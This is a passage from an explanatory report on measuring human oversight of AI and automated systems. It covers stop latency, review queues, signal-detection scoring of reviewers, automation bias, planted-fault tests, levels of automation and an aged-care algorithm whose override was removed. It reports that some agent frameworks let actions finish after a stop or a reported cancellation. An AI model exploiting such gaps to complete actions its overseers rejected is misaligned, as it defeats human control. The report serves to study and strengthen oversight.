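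Built-in controls can also fail to stop some actions. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six software frameworks for building agents. Five can pause for approval before an action, but in all five, another action running in parallel could finish while the person was still deciding, so even an instant rejection would have come too late to stop it. Some tools also completed their work after the software had reported them cancelled. The approval problem did not appear on a benchmark of realistic service tasks, where the models made their changes one at a time, so it may be uncommon in everyday use. Khan fixed it by routing every action through a gate outside the framework.

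Large deployments are also harder to stop. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that an effective stop may require action in several places, each under a different company's control, and that no stop can undo what an agent has already done to other systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions. It makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for undoing the effects when necessary. Testers should therefore run the clock until the last process has ended, and time the reversal separately.

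### Several agents, one reviewer

If several agents send requests to the same person, queueing time adds to the latency. Suppose each agent sends two requests an hour at random moments and does other work while it waits. One reviewer handles the requests in order and takes two minutes on average, so they can handle 30 an hour. In the standard queueing model, which assumes exponentially distributed review times, the average time from request to decision is $1/(\mu - \lambda)$ hours, where $\mu$ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle per hour and $\lambda$ is the number that arrive per hour.

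| Agents | Requests per hour | Average time to a decision | Chance of a decision within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 3 min | 96% |
| 10 | 20 | 6 min | 81% |
| 14 | 28 | 30 min | 28% |
| 15 | 30 | Grows without limit | Falls towards zero |

In every row, the reviewer spends an average of two minutes on a request, so an organisation that times only the review would see no difference between 5 agents and 14.

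The wait for review is less dangerous if the agent holds the action until somebody approves it, though the delay may still harm a patient or customer. If the agent goes ahead unless somebody objects, every minute in the queue reduces the time margin by a minute.

Reviewing fewer cases shortens the queue, but the organisation must then pick out the cases the AI system is likely to have got wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI systems support this selection. They gave 16 systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and verdicts below a confidence threshold would go to a human. The researchers chose the thresholds using half of the cases and tested them on the other half.

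Two of the systems were almost equally accurate when they worked alone: GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of the verdicts right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To qualify for the same reliability target of 76%, however, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. The reliability of the combined system is

$$R = c\,a + (1 - c)\,h$$

where $c$ is the share of cases accepted without review, $a$ is the accuracy on those cases and $h$ is the reviewers' success rate. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The reported results imply that about 84% of its unreviewed verdicts were correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

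The exact gap between the two systems is less certain than it looks. Systems output only a limited number of distinct confidence values, so the available thresholds often overshoot the target. Sonnet 5 reached an estimated reliability of 85.6% and GPT-5.4 reached 82.8%, both well above the 76% target. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems across many targets. They also assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of cases correctly, and no clinician reviewed the cases for the study.

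READY measures the share of cases that need review, not how long they wait. The queueing formula can connect the two. Suppose 75 cases arrive per hour and the reviewer can again handle 30. At a review share of 29.6%, the reviewer receives about 22 cases an hour, and the average time to a decision is just under 8 minutes. At 39.2%, the reviewer receives 29.4 cases an hour, and the average time rises to 100 minutes.

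### Drills, timestamps and replays

The most direct test is an unannounced drill. Testers plant a harmless sign of trouble at a random moment during ordinary work and measure the time until the operator's response takes effect. Participants in an experiment usually know something is going to happen, so they probably pay more attention than they would on a dull shift. Drills should cover nights and busy periods, and testers should count a missing response as late rather than leave it out.

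It takes many drills to show that an operator reliably intervenes in time. An operator who succeeds in 20 out of 20 could still have a true success rate as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing a rate of at least 95% requires 59 successes in a row. Holding that many drills close together may put operators on their guard, so an organisation might have to spread them over months or pool the results of people who do the same job, though pooling can hide one slow operator.

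Timestamps show how long each step took if the log records the steps separately. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering that Wang and Zhou studied, the driver started to act before the assistance switched off. A log that recorded only the switch-off would date the driver's response slightly too late. The typical difference in their data was 0.08 seconds, but it could be much larger for an agent that finishes a long task before it responds to the human. The final timestamp should come from the system that the agent was changing, such as the mail server or the database, because Khan's results show that a framework can report a successful stop while a tool is still running.

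A third check uses real incidents. An investigator replays the log, marks the earliest sign of trouble and the last moment when intervening would have prevented the harm, and compares the window between them with the latencies from drills. If the window was 30 seconds and the operator's latencies match the worked example, the operator had about a 79% chance of preventing the harm.

The start of the window is its least certain point, because signs look more obvious to someone who knows the outcome. Wang, Wen and colleagues compared the step where they placed the original error with the step that human annotators marked as decisive. The two were at most one step apart in only 59% of 88 runs, partly because the definitions differ. Investigators should therefore report a range of plausible windows.

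A fast response isn't necessarily a good one. Liang and colleagues report that tight deadlines can make drivers take over sooner but drive worse, because they overreact. *Assessment of the cooperation between driver and vehicle automation* (2023) identifies 34 indicators of how well a driver and an automated system work together, and reaction times are only one way of measuring them. A reviewer can almost always respond in time by rejecting every request within a second, or by approving everything to keep review times low, without being able to tell a wrong output from a right one.

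## Understanding: can the operator tell a wrong output from a right one?

An operator with plenty of time can still approve a wrong output. To avoid this, the operator needs to understand both the situation and the system. Asking operators whether they feel well informed is the simplest way to assess that understanding, but they can feel well informed, and even know what is going on, without noticing that an output is wrong.

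### Feeling informed, knowing the situation, catching errors

| | How to measure it | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling informed | Ask operators to rate their own confidence or understanding | Whether the feeling is justified |
| Knowing the situation | Freeze the task and ask factual questions about it | Whether the operator would notice a wrong output |
| Catching errors | Plant known errors and count how many the operator rejects | Whether the operator would catch other kinds of error |

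Self-ratings can mislead even when people answer honestly. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students made diagnoses before and after using an AI system. The AI made 65 of them more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. The ratings showed whether the AI had changed a student's mind, but not whether the change was for the better.

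The best-known test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. An operator works in a simulator, which freezes at a random moment and blanks its displays. The operator answers three kinds of question. An air traffic controller might be asked how high a certain aircraft is flying, which two aircraft are on conflicting courses, and which aircraft will need an instruction in the next two minutes. Testers repeat the freeze several times and compare the answers with the simulator's record.

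SAGAT can reveal that a confident operator has lost track of events. But it requires a task that testers can interrupt, and its questions may teach operators what to watch. The questions about the near future also overlap with predictability, so a combined measure should not count them twice. Most importantly, the test doesn't show what the operator would do with a wrong output. A welfare reviewer could remember every figure in a file and still accept a risk score that contradicts them.

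Testing this directly requires planting errors, called seeded faults, to see whether the operator catches them. The results need careful scoring, because a reviewer who rejects every output would catch every fault without being able to tell wrong outputs from right ones.

### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task. Here the signal is a wrong output. The hit rate $H$ is the share of wrong outputs the operator rejects, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of right outputs the operator rejects.

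Signal detection theory assumes that every output arouses some amount of suspicion. The amount varies from case to case along a bell curve, and wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average. The operator rejects an output when suspicion passes a threshold. Two numbers then describe the operator:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $z$ is the inverse of the function $\Phi$ used for intervention times, so $z(0.8)$ is the point on the standard bell curve with 80% of the area to its left. The sensitivity $d'$ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the operator's average suspicion of wrong outputs and of right ones. It is zero for someone who rejects outputs at random. The criterion $c$ is zero when the threshold for rejecting an output lies midway between the two averages, and positive when the threshold is higher.

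Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 5% |
| Sensitivity $d'$ | 1.68 | 1.64 |
| Criterion $c$ | 0 | 0.82 |
| Wrong outputs let through | 20 | 50 |
| Right outputs rejected | 180 | 45 |

Reviewers A and B are almost equally good at telling wrong outputs from right ones, but B lets through two and a half times as many errors as A. Training B to recognise errors would not address this, because B only needs to act on weaker suspicions. With the threshold at zero, B would have a hit rate of 79% and a false-alarm rate of 21%, nearly the same as A's.

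Overall accuracy is misleading here, because a reviewer who approved everything would score 90%. B gets 90.5% of decisions right and A gets 80%, but A catches 30 more errors than B and raises 135 more false alarms. A is therefore the better choice if a missed error does more than 4.5 times as much damage as a false alarm.

Sensitivity is the better measure of understanding, because the threshold also depends on instructions, incentives and temperament. The hit rate is still needed to determine how much protection a reviewer provides. The meaning of the threshold, $c$, depends on which event a study counts as the signal. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts correct advice, so a negative $c$ there means that the person accepts advice readily.

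Real reviewers can do much worse than A and B. For *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if the function's result breaks a stated rule. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. These pooled rates imply a $d'$ of about 0.6 and a $c$ of about 0.33, so the programmers had trouble telling correct assertions from incorrect ones and leaned towards accepting both. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

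### "Looks Fine to Me"

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured what people felt, did and achieved while supervising the same AI agent. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they accepted plausible work without much checking and sometimes realised this only afterwards. In an experiment, 36 people then each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks.

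The agent's code had to pass some automatic checks before a participant could finish a task. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Each participant encountered each of the following twice:

- correct code, which passed the checks;
- a silent defect, which broke a requirement but still passed the checks;
- a blatant defect, which failed the checks and came with a comment that exposed the problem.

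In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges and refunds. The silent defect ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguished three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how confident participants were in the final code and how thoroughly they thought they had checked it, both rated from 1 to 5. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as inspecting code, running tests or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

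Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). Most participants had tried to check the code.

| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks | Share of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory checks | 65 | 92% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 49% |
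| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 | 42% |
| Fixed the defect | 26 | 37% |

The other two fixes happened without a targeted check of this kind. In five cases, participants saw the revealing evidence but misread it.

Participants were almost as confident when they missthe defect as when they fixed it. They gave a confidence rating of 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they missed it. They then saw their results, but in the second round the averages were still 4.22 when they fixed it and 3.94 when they missed it.

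Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 for silent defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on average for the one they fixed. But people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than people who gave themselves low ratings. An organisation could therefore use these ratings to spot when an operator is checking less thoroughly than usual, but not to rank its operators.

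Behavioural oversight agreed with effective oversight only when the researchers looked at what each check could reveal. Using a log of whether participants did any extra checking, 92% of tasks would have counted as overseen. When participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, they fixed it in 26 of 35 cases, compared with 2 of the other 36. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed. Successful participants spent more of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so a monitor that treats keystrokes as a sign of attention could rate them as less attentive than those who failed. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

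The 39% is specific to these defects, because success ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. The study also doesn't report how often participants "corrected" code that was already right, so it gives a hit rate but no $d'$.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output and discount evidence against it. It can lead to errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it.

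*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

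These gaps probably overstate the harm, because correct suggestions may have raised the first figure in each pair above what the radiologists would have achieved alone. A stricter method, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) attributes to Goddard and colleagues, counts only cases where wrong advice overturns a correct judgement, so people must record a judgement before they see the advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used such a design and found that members of the general public switched to incorrect advice at a rate of 9.0%, and West Point cadets at a rate of 3.9%.

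Expertise often helps operators recognize wrong outputs. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. False AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%. The share stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers.

Some experiments find no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in what they were judging. People may even be more sceptical of AI than of colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that a second reader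 would correct a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from an AI as when it came from a human. Having the AI read first still did not improve overall accuracy, because the AI had more false positives to begin with.

The bias therefore depends on the people and the task, so an organisation can't apply a laboratory figure to its own staff.

### When errors are rare

People get worse at spotting something the rarer it is and the longer they have to watch for it. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes this "vigilance decrement" as well documented. It is a serious problem for supervising AI because errors become rarer as systems improve.

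Some of the decline can be a reasonable response to a reliable system. Suppose reviewer A wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting missed errors and false alarms equally. If a share $p$ of outputs is wrong, the best threshold is $c = \ln\!\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)/d'$.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Best threshold $c$ | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 80% |
| 10% | 1.31 | 32% |
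| 1% | 2.73 | 3% |

A's sensitivity is 1.68 in every row. An equally capable and attentive reviewer would catch almost nothing once errors became rare, because most suspicions would be false alarms. With 1% of outputs wrong, keeping the threshold at zero makes sense only if a missed error is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. An organisation that takes this view has to tell its reviewers so, and must not penalise them for the resulting false alarms.

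Operators' attention also fades. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a proposal for dividing work between people and AI in software security, reports that Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions did little to prevent it. The monotony of the work may contribute. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors disliked the repetition and were unsure whether their feedback changed anything. The study was about working conditions, so it doesn't show how many errors they missed.

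A visible failure may restore attention, but perhaps only briefly. Participants in "Looks Fine to Me" fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a blatant one. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so this evidence is tentative.

### Explanations, forced judgement and practice

Explanations seem to change how often people accept an AI's output more than how well they judge it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, a written explanation, or both. Treating wrong advice as the signal, their results translate into these figures:

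| | Verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice (hits) | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Rejected right advice (false alarms) | 32.2% | 22.6% |
| Sensitivity $d'$ | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Criterion $c$ | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues found that the extra information raised the share of correct decisions but did not detectably improve participants' ability to tell right advice from wrong. Participants caught fewer of the AI's errors. They mostly agreed more often with an AI that was usually right, and would have scored 75% by agreeing every time.

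The separate verdicts increased acceptance only when they matched. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its two verdicts matched. Participants therefore took agreement as a sign of correctness even though it wasn't one.

Explanations didn't help Kaufman and Murali's programmers either. Comments that left out part of what an assertion required made them more confident than no comment did (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5) and less accurate than complete comments did. The three experiments in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) ended with an interface that spelled out an agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

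There are exceptions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance, but only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A proof that a reader can check line by line might meet this condition, but a fluent account of why a patient is low-risk probably doesn't. In one experiment in *Confirmation bias*, reading arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, though it gave no overall advantage.

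Another approach makes people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions, this "cognitive forcing" reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three versions failed to reduce bias in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that stricter versions improve decisions but make the system less pleasant to use. Even when the earlier judgement changes nobody's mind, it shows what the reviewer would have decided alone.

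The evidence on practice is mixed, partly because "practice" can mean repetition, skill at the underlying task or experience with AI agents. In "Looks Fine to Me", participants fixed 27.8% of silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. They did extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but were better at recognising a defect in the second. They had seen their results in between, so feedback may have helped more than repetition. Programming skill also seemed to help, although the groups were small. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of silent defects and the six beginners fixed 16.7%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

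Experience with AI appeared to matter in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). AI advice lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 9 points among those who had. When the system withheld some of its predictions, the experienced clinicians regained all 9 points, while the others regained only 3 of their 12. Clinicians who choose to use such tools may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that experience caused the difference.

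### Planting faults in ordinary work

Experiments like these can't tell a hospital how well its own reviewers understand its own system. A seeded-fault test can measure this, whereas Chatrath and colleagues had to assume a success rate for their reviewers:

1. Testers collect outputs with known errors, preferably ones that the system itself has made in the past.
2. They mix these with ordinary outputs in the reviewer's queue, at unpredictable moments.
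3. They record what the reviewer accepts and rejects, and intercept any planted fault that gets through before it can do harm.
4. They check a sample of the ordinary outputs independently and calculate the hit rate, false-alarm rate, $d'$ and $c$.

The independent check matters because testers may mistake a wrong output for a right one and count its rejection as a false alarm. The formulas also don't work if either rate is exactly 0% or 100%. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the total number of cases.

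Ghanem proposes several indicators for such a programme. Reviewers would periodically search for planted faults without the AI's help, to test whether they could still do the job themselves. Organisations would track the catch rate during ordinary work to see whether vigilance is fading. They would also record how often reviewers state a judgement before seeing the AI's, and how often the two judgements differ.

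Another of Ghanem's indicators compares how often reviewers override the AI with how often it is wrong. A reviewer who never overrides a system with known errors is rubber-stamping. But a reviewer who overrides about as often as the system errs may still be rejecting correct outputs. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases, fairly close to its 25% error rate, but about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice.

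Ghanem also suggests dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors by their miss rate on errors planted independently of the AI. If a reviewer misses 50% of the AI's own errors and 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2.5. Ghanem interprets a ratio above 1 as a sign that the reviewer and the AI share blind spots, perhaps because the reviewer reads the AI's answer first and adopts its assumptions. It could also mean that the planted errors were easier to spot. Either way, the catch rate on planted errors would overstate how many of the AI's own errors the reviewer catches. Ghanem's article proposes these indicators but reports no experiment, so we don't yet know how well they work in practice.

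### What planted faults miss

The catch rate can depend as much on the choice of faults as on the reviewer. Reviewers in "Looks Fine to Me" caught the easiest silent defect 75% of the time and the hardest 8% of the time. Testers should therefore report results for each type of fault, especially since an organisation could raise its score by choosing easy ones. They also need enough faults of each type, because small samples are as unreliable here as in drills.

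Planting faults also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. If 1% of real outputs are wrong and testers raise this to 5%, reviewers have good reason to flag outputs on weaker evidence. This may be welcome, and Ghanem recommends planted faults partly to keep reviewers alert. But the measured catch rate is for reviewers who know they are being tested, and it may fall if the programme ends.

As in forecasting tests, testers can only plant kinds of error they have thought of, and reviewers learn to look for these. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists did not notice it. A high catch rate for nodules is weak evidence that someone would notice an unexpected problem.

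A reviewer who looks at one output at a time can't see some errors. For example, a hiring system might rank women slightly too low even though each ranking looks defensible. Gaube and colleagues assign this kind of problem to people who monitor many decisions together. Detecting other errors requires facts missing from the file, or knowledge that nobody has yet. Testers can't plant errors they can't recognise themselves, so the catch rate covers only recognisable errors. If a reviewer catches 80% of those, but a quarter of all errors are unrecognisable, the reviewer catches only 60% of all errors.

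A reviewer may also notice an error and leave it uncorrected. Participants in "Looks Fine to Me" recognised a silent defect in 30 cases but failed to fix it in four of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A test should therefore record separately whether the reviewer noticed the error and whether they corrected it, because a reviewer who notices errors but finds them hard to correct doesn't need more training in spotting them.

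## Authority: how much can the human change?

An operator who recognises an error also needs the authority to correct it. What they are permitted to change can differ from what they can change in practice. A reviewer may be permitted to override a decision, but a later program ignores the override. Another reviewer may have a password that lets them change a record, but a manager forbids them to do so. Engineers have long ranked automated systems by how much is left to the human, but these rankings are too coarse to show differences between permission and practical ability.

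### Levels of automation

The most influential ranking has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. For cars, the usual reference is SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a standard with six levels, numbered 0 to 5. For weapons, *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) uses a slightly modified version of Noel Sharkey's five levels.

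| Human's role | Sheridan and Verplank | SAE (cars) | Sharkey (weapons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Must approve the system's choice | 5 | No equivalent | 3 |
| Supervises and can step in | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Has no part while the system runs | 7–10 | 4–5 | 5 |

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, "Level 5" therefore means that a human must approve each action, while on the other two scales it means that no human is involved.

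Levels rank systems but don't show how far apart they are. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, going from level 5 to level 6 changes the human's authority, because the computer stops waiting for approval and acts unless the human stops it. Going from level 7 to level 8 doesn't change that authority, because the only difference is that the computer no longer reports what it did unless the human asks.

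SAE International calls its levels of driving automation "nominal", meaning that the numbers are just names, and rules out fractions such as 2.5. Manufacturers assign a level based on what they designed a feature to do, not on a measurement. A Level 3 feature needs a user who is ready to take over on request. If the user falls asleep, the feature is still Level 3 and the user still counts as the "fallback-ready user".

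The level can also depend on how someone describes the task. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss a salvo of missiles that coordinate to avoid hitting the same target. Each missile arguably selects its own target, which would put it at the fifth level. But they conclude that the targeting decisions are the operator's if the operator has ordered the destruction of a specific line of tanks.

Levels of automation are least suited to describing what engineers call shared control, in which the human and the machine do the same thing at the same time. For example, a driver and a lane-keeping system may both apply force to the steering wheel. Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama (2015), in *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status*, argue that levels of automation can't describe this case. They point to an alternative from Abbink and colleagues, the "level of haptic authority",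 which concerns how forcefully the steering wheel connects the driver's inputs with the machine's.

Two systems at the same level of automation can leave people with different amounts of control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of automated steering in a simulator, both meant to represent SAE Level 2. With shared control, the 24 drivers could steer together with the automation throughout. With traded control, the automation stopped steering when a driver turned the wheel with more than a small force. In every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. Drivers reacted sooner under shared control, and their minimum time to collision was longer.

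### Counting the options left to the human

In *A Continuous and Quantitative Metric for the Levels of Automation*, Braun, Flad and Hohmann wanted a numerical measure of automation that also covered shared control. They reviewed 14 earlier scales, the oldest a 1958 scale with 17 levels of mechanisation. Only one, by Wei and colleagues, produced a number. It divides the total weight of the automated tasks by the total weight of all tasks, giving more weight to complex or critical ones. Each task must count as either automated or not, so the scale can't measure shared control, such as two parties turning the same wheel.

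Braun and colleagues instead measure how many options the automation leaves to the human. For a single quantity such as a car's speed, the calculation has four steps:

1. For each possible change $a$, such as accelerating at 1 metre per second squared, find the lowest cost $\xi(a)$ at which the human can bring it about. The cost could be the effort of pressing a pedal. If the human can't bring about the change at all, the cost is infinite.
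2. Turn the cost into availability, $e^{-\xi(a)}$. This is 1 for a change that costs nothing and 0 for an impossible one.
3. Calculate the spread of the available options, $\zeta = \int (a - \mu)^2\, e^{-\xi(a)}\, da$. Here $\mu$ is the nearest peak in availability, meaning a change that is easier than those on either side of it.
4. Compare the spread with automation, $\zeta_a$, with the spread under manual control, $\zeta_m$. The level of automation is $\alpha = 1 - \zeta_a/\zeta_m$.

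The level is 0 if the automation takes nothing away and 1 if it leaves only its own choice.

Suppose that accelerating or braking by 1 metre per second squared takes a driver one unit of effort, doing so by 2 takes two units, and so on. Under manual control, the availability of an option is 0.37 at the first rate and 0.14 at the second, and the spread of all the options is 4. If the accelerator pushes back, so that any acceleration requires one extra unit of effort, the availability of the gentler acceleration falls from 0.37 to 0.14, and the spread of all the options falls to 2.74. The level of automation is then 1 − 2.74/4, or 0.32.

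| What the car does | Spread of options | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the driver alone | 4 | 0 |
| Makes acceleration harder | 2.74 | 0.32 |
| Blocks acceleration | 2 | 0.5 |
| Brakes fully, whatever the driver does | 0 | 1 |

### Three cars approaching an obstacle

Braun and colleagues tried their measure on a simulated car that approaches a stationary one from 150 metres away. With assistance system A, the driver has full control until 100 metres from the stationary car, where the accelerator starts to push back with increasing force. At 50 metres, the system starts to brake gently, but the driver can still overrule it. For the last 30 metres, it makes an emergency stop regardless of what the driver does. Systems B and C differ from A only in the accelerator.

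| System | Force of the accelerator | Where the force starts | Average level over 150 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Standard | 100 m | 0.5577 |
| B | Double | 100 m | 0.5725 |
| C | Double | 130 m | 0.6372 |

B scores higher than A because a stronger counterforce makes acceleration harder and therefore less available to the driver. C scores higher still because it begins to restrict the driver 30 metres earlier. The earlier start adds more than four times as much to the average as doubling the force does. A already averages about 0.77 between 100 and 30 metres, so extra force can raise the level there only a limited amount, while C also restricts the driver on a stretch where A and B do not.

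The measure distinguishes systems that a label would group together. SAE International puts automatic emergency braking at Level 0 because it intervenes only for a moment, but the option-based level reaches 1 during the emergency stop. The average is less informative about any one moment. With system A, the driver has every option for a third of the distance and none for a fifth. A system that removed 56% of the options throughout would have almost the same average, but its driver could still act in the last 30 metres.

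### Why more options need not mean more control

If a fault in the simplified car blocks the brakes instead of the accelerator, the spread is still 2 and the level of automation is still 0.5, because accelerating and braking are symmetrical in the formula. But a driver heading for an obstacle would need the brakes much more than the accelerator.

Braun and colleagues' measure leaves out people's reasons for acting and how people take in information and reach decisions. The researchers think a future measure should include these factors, but consider them too poorly understood to quantify yet. Their measure therefore describes what a person could physically do. It can't show whether the person knows an option exists or whether that option would help.

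Averaging causes another problem. When a system has several independent quantities, such as speed and direction, its overall level is the plain average of their levels. If an operator can adjust nine settings on a drone freely but can't stop it from firing, the average is only 0.1. The same happens with groups of machines, where nine manually flown drones would offset one that nobody can control. Anyone using the measure should report the separate levels, or at least the highest.

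The formula also fails for a basic form of human oversight, in which a reviewer chooses "approve" or "reject". It measures the spread around each easy option, and two exact options have none, so the reviewer's choice scores 1, the same as full automation. Braun and colleagues say engineers can easily adapt the measure to systems with separate steps, but the adapted version would have to count the options themselves as well as the spread around them.

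The figures also depend on how effort is measured. In the simplified car, doubling every effort value raises the level for the stiffer accelerator from 0.32 to 0.43, although the car is unchanged. Comparing two systems therefore requires the same measure of effort for both, ideally one based on measurements of real people.

One could instead count the actions available to the machine. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) defines each level of automation by the set of actions the automation can take. This is a weaker measure of human authority, because a machine can gain a power without the human losing it. For example, a car may be able to brake by itself while the driver can still brake too.

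In the simulator study, George and colleagues expected drivers who had to use more force to feel less in control, but found no such relationship. Drivers who reacted later felt slightly more in control. Some drivers wrote that they felt more in control when they could override the car easily, and less when forces acted against their intention. The study had 24 participants, all aged 23 to 36 and recruited around one university, and George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary. The results also don't refute the option-based measure, because people can feel in control without being in control. But they do suggest that the total force a person uses matters less than whether the machine gives way when it should.

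Once an operator has spotted an error, the options that matter are those that would prevent the harm. One may be enough if it works, and in an organisation, whether it works depends on much more than physical effort.

### Authority within an organisation

The value of an override depends on whether the rules permit it, whether it takes effect, whether somebody else can undo it and what burden it places on the person who uses it. Operators have formal authority over what the rules permit them to change, and effective authority over what they can actually change.

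In November 2025, Australian aged-care assessors lost their formal authority to override the Integrated Assessment Tool, an algorithm that determines how much funding older people are eligible for and how urgently they need support at home. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a Senate inquiry heard that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. The independent senator David Pocock asked what the point of the assessors was if they couldn't override the tool.

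EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises an October 2026 report on the tool by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Ombudsman found that assessors have no legal power to replace a result, even one they judge clinically inappropriate, and concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The investigation did not establish how often the results are wrong.

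The minister, Sam Rae, maintained that the algorithm does not replace assessors, but workers disagreed (HelloCare, *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors*, 2026). Both sides have a point, since assessors still carry out the assessments but can't change the algorithm's result. They might still influence that result through the answers they enter, which would give them more effective authority than formal authority. This would be a poor substitute for an override, because the record wouldn't show that a human had disagreed.

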